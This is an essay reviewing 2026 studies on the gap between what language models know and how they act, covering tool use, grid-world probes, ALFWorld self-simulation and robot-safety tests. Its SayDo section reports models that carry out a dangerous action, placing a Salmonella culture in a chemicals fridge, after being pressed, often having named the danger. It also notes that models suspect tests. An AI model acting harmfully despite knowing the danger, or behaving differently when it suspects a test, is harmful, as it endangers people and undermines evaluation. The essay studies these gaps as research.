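The situational-awareness score in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed measure. It averages results on tasks that include inferring causes from a passage of text, recognising misuse, and planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, so a model could raise its score by getting better at block puzzles.

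The reviewers judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The verdict became "highly implausible" when they scored the studies more strictly and "weakly plausible" when they scored them more generously. Situational awareness was the only one of the eight properties they reviewed whose verdict changed direction. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it can't establish what current models know. It also treats situational awareness as a whole, but a model that fails to notice a test may still know what its commands do.

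Three studies from 2026 ask narrower questions and compare what models know with how they act. Each avoids some of the reviewers' criticisms.

### Naming a tool and using it

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, such as a weather service, some needed only the model's own abilities, such as translation, and others required both. In one condition, the researchers asked the model which tools the task needed but did not let it carry out the task. In the other, the model did the task and could use any tools.

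They scored each set of tools by its overlap with the correct set:

score = tools in both sets / tools in either set.

If a task needs only a weather tool and the model picks a weather tool and a calendar, it scores 1/2. If the task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for picking none and 0 for picking any. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the models, first for naming tools and then for using them.

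| Model | Tools required | Mixed tasks | No tools required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 / 84 | 54 / 37 | 24 / 46 |
| GPT-5 | 97 / 81 | 86 / 37 | 94 / 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 / 94 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 / 86 | 74 / 57 | 37 / 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98 / 96 | 62 / 56 | 45 / 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 / 97 | 58 / 53 | 33 / 17 |

Each score in the last column is the percentage of tasks for which the model picked no tools. When asked, GPT-5 correctly said that no tool was needed in 94% of these tasks, but it refrained from using one in only 59%. In 39% of them, it said that no tool was needed and then used one anyway. GPT-4o often did the opposite, saying that a tool was needed and then not using one, so an incorrect statement doesn't always lead to an incorrect action.

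Reasoning before acting helped when tools were required. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B named the right tools almost perfectly with or without reasoning, but its score for using them rose from 57 without reasoning to 97 with it. Reasoning did much less to stop models from using tools they didn't need.

Calling an unnecessary tool isn't always irrational, though. A model can correctly say that it doesn't need a dictionary to translate a sentence and still look up a word to be safe. The model is asked which tools are needed only in the first condition, and a tool can be useful without being needed. The gap between what a model says and what it does is more convincing when the model names a tool that the task requires and then doesn't use it.

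Memorisation can't easily explain the gap, since the model gets the same tasks in both conditions. Learned phrasing is a more serious worry, because a model could have picked up a general rule about which requests need tools without assessing its own abilities. The measure also mixes different kinds of knowledge. Li, Yue and colleagues count a tool as external if it meets any of six criteria, including access to live data, access to private data and heavy computation. Only one criterion is about changing the world, such as sending an email or restarting a server, so most of what the study calls "knowing" is about the model's limits rather than its influence.

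### Walking into a wall

The grid-world study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, comes closer to testing knowledge of influence. It tested only one model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It could see the whole grid at every step, and every move had a predictable result.

The researchers estimated what the model believed about its position, the key and the door using *probes*, small classifiers trained to read this information from the model's internal activity. The belief-action gap is then

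gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

with both values calculated from the estimated beliefs and the preferences inferred from the model's moves. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the model is in one square and 0.2 that it is in another. Moving right is worth 2 from the first square and nothing from the second, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Right has an expected value of 1.6 and up has 1, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

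Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning seemed to bring its moves more into line with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became harder to read. For grid states that the probes hadn't trained on, the position probe's best guess was exactly right 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. By the end of reasoning, the model's internal activity may have had more to do with its next move, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it lost track of its position.

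These numbers depend on a rather poor estimate of the model's preferences. The estimate predicted 29% of new moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted preferences separately for the two conditions, which could account for part of the drop in the gap. This is a version of the mixed-measure problem, since the gap combines errors in the estimated beliefs, errors in the estimated preferences and any real failure to act on the model's beliefs and preferences.

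Direct questions avoid some of this difficulty. The researchers asked the model about the grid and about the results of possible moves, such as "if you move left now, will you hit a wall?". Questions like this test an action-effect model. They looked closely at three moves into a wall, and each time the model correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. A stock phrase or a memorised benchmark is unlikely to produce the right answer about a particular square. But three cases are very few, and the model answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out only then that the direction was blocked.

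The researchers then repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning during 1,276 decisions to see which move it would make at each point. On average, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's answers about the current state of the grid changed in only 14 of those cases, so the changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid.

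### Changing the reasoning and changing the activity behind it

To find out what controlled the choice, the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and the reasoning it had written for another, in which it had chosen a different move. The model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning, even though it had the correct grid. When they made it choose, the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. The move it had originally chosen for that grid got only 0.13 to 0.17.

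Another test added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched every time when the probability it gave its eventual move was below 0.7, and still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers adjusted the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where another probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was. Pushing this activity towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size did. Replacing all the activity at those 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

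So a probe can find information in a model that has little effect on what the model does next, at least under the edits the researchers tried. The comparison with text isn't quite fair, because the borrowed reasoning replaced everything the model had written up to that point, while the internal edits left its earlier reasoning in place, where the model could still use it. The added sentence was short, but it named the move outright. Following it shows that the model is easily influenced by what is in its reasoning, but doesn't show that the model compared the results of two moves.

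### Imagining the result before acting

Some designers of AI agents try to connect a model's knowledge to its choices by having it predict the result of each possible action and then rate the options. *EVOKE* (2026) argues that language models already know many of these results from pretraining, for example that placing an order completes a purchase on almost any shopping site. If so, the main problem is getting models to use what they know.

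Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested what imagining adds. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which a player finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four actions from 1 to 9, one of which was impossible. A planning program with access to every object's location had already computed the best action.

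The researchers changed only one part of this procedure, a short note attached to each action. The note contained the model's own prediction of what would happen, the true result, or a placebo, such as neutral text of the same length. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose a best action.

| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
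| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True result, with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models used the notes, since true results improved their choices and misleading results worsened them. The models' own predictions made almost no difference to their choices.

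The reason depended on the model. Llama lacked the knowledge, predicting success for 86% of the actions that would fail. In one case it was already standing at a bin and predicted that it would go to the bin and find the CD it needed, when the game would have replied "Nothing happens." The larger models, Qwen and Gemma, made this mistake for only about a quarter of the impossible actions. But the ones they identified were mostly those they would have rated lowest anyway, so they were already using most of their knowledge.

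Llama's accuracy was 72.6% when it received Qwen's predictions, about 5 points higher than with no notes and 6 points higher than with its own predictions. A model of what actions do can therefore help a system choose between them, even if another system supplies that model.

Some of the advantage of true results came from information that no player could have deduced. When the best action was to look somewhere new, such as in a closed cupboard, the true result revealed what was inside and raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points.

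### Imagined results over a whole game

The predictions were more useful when Qwen and Gemma played 134 complete games, each proposing its own actions and then rating them. The table shows the percentage of games they finished successfully.

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first choice without rating options | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rate options without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
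| Rate options with a reminder of earlier observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Rate options with the model's own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Rate options with true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen's own predictions were often wrong, but they helped it as much as the true results did. When it went somewhere new because it had predicted that the object it needed was there, it was right 32% of the time, twice the success rate of its first visits without notes. It also returned less often to places it had already searched. A reminder of what it had seen at each place, with no prediction, gave two-thirds of the benefit.

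Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly restate information the model already has, at the moment it is needed. Qwen's long record of the game already contained the information, but Qwen used it better when a note placed it next to the relevant action. This is good evidence that a model can have information without using it well. Gemma's results are less encouraging. Rating options without notes hurt its performance, and adding predictions only made up for that harm. Gemma did slightly better when it took its first choice.

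Of the three studies, this one deals best with the reviewers' criticisms. ALFWorld is public, so the models may have read about it, but familiarity with the games should help in every condition. The models were also poor at predicting which objects they would find, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the answers. The researchers compare each prediction with what the game does, so a model can't score well by repeating learned phrasing. They also distinguish knowing whether an action will work from knowing what it will reveal. The study is still limited to one text game, predictions one step ahead, and three open models of modest size, so it doesn't establish what larger models can do.

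A more direct way to test whether a self-model matters is to keep it the same and change only whether it controls the choice. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes such an experiment on a neural network that had learned to predict the effects of interventions on itself. The network did better when it used these predictions to choose than when it chose at random. Overall, though, it did no better than a simple rule based on remembered effects. The self-model did much better than the rule when effects were redundant, as when two parts do the same job and removing either one alone changes nothing, but much worse on ordinary decisions.

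### Newer models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol alongside 17 faster systems, most of them built to pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. The 19,663 test situations came from text games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. For each one, the researchers asked separately for the next action and for facts such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying and whether an action was allowed. GPT-6.1 Sol's results were:

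| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong action 30% of the time when it misread the situation and 10% of the time when it had all the facts right. About 85% of its wrong actions still came in situations where it had all the facts right, because those made up 94% of all situations.

Answering every question correctly also doesn't show that a model knew enough to choose an action. A robot might know that it is in the kitchen with empty hands and still not know which cupboard contains the mug. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore propose checking that at least one action would be right in all the situations that share the same correct answers. If no action would be, the model may choose wrongly because it doesn't know a fact that the questions didn't cover.

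In newly generated situations that pass this check, some models could read all the facts from the record of events, and could choose perfectly when given only the facts, but scored 20 to 45 points lower when they had to do both. When a short program combined the models' own answers, it chose correctly 96–100% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term *knowing-doing gap* for a similar problem, in which a model can describe the right procedure but can't carry it out. The generated situations are stronger evidence than the 85% figure because the models demonstrably had everything they needed to choose correctly.

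*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models act on their knowledge of harm. The six models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Each received harmless-sounding instructions in a scene with a hidden danger. In one task, a person asked the model to put everything that needed to stay cold in the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was only for chemicals. If a model refused, the person pressed it up to three times without adding any information about the danger.

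Alt gave the models the same tasks in six forms, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm, but the rise came entirely from the three models with publicly available weights: DeepSeek (2% to 80%), Kimi (12% to 80%) and Qwen (42% to 90%). The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no clear trend. For some models, then, answers in chat can be a very poor guide to what the model will do with a robot.

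Models pointed out the danger before acting in 73% of the episodes that ended in a dangerous action. The figure was 90% when they answered in a single turn and 55% when they acted step by step. In about a third of the step-by-step failures they never mentioned the danger, so in some of those cases they may not have noticed it. Part of the difference may also be due to measurement, since the step-by-step episodes had less text to check.

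Claude Fable 5.2 pointed out the danger in all but one of its dangerous episodes, so in those cases it knew what the action could do. It may have failed to use that knowledge, or it may have used it and decided that the person in charge had the right to take the risk. It could also have suspected that the laboratory wasn't real. Early versions of the tasks often made models suspect a test, so Alt added ordinary jobs before each dangerous one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the person's authority and the model's beliefs about the setting while keeping the danger the same.
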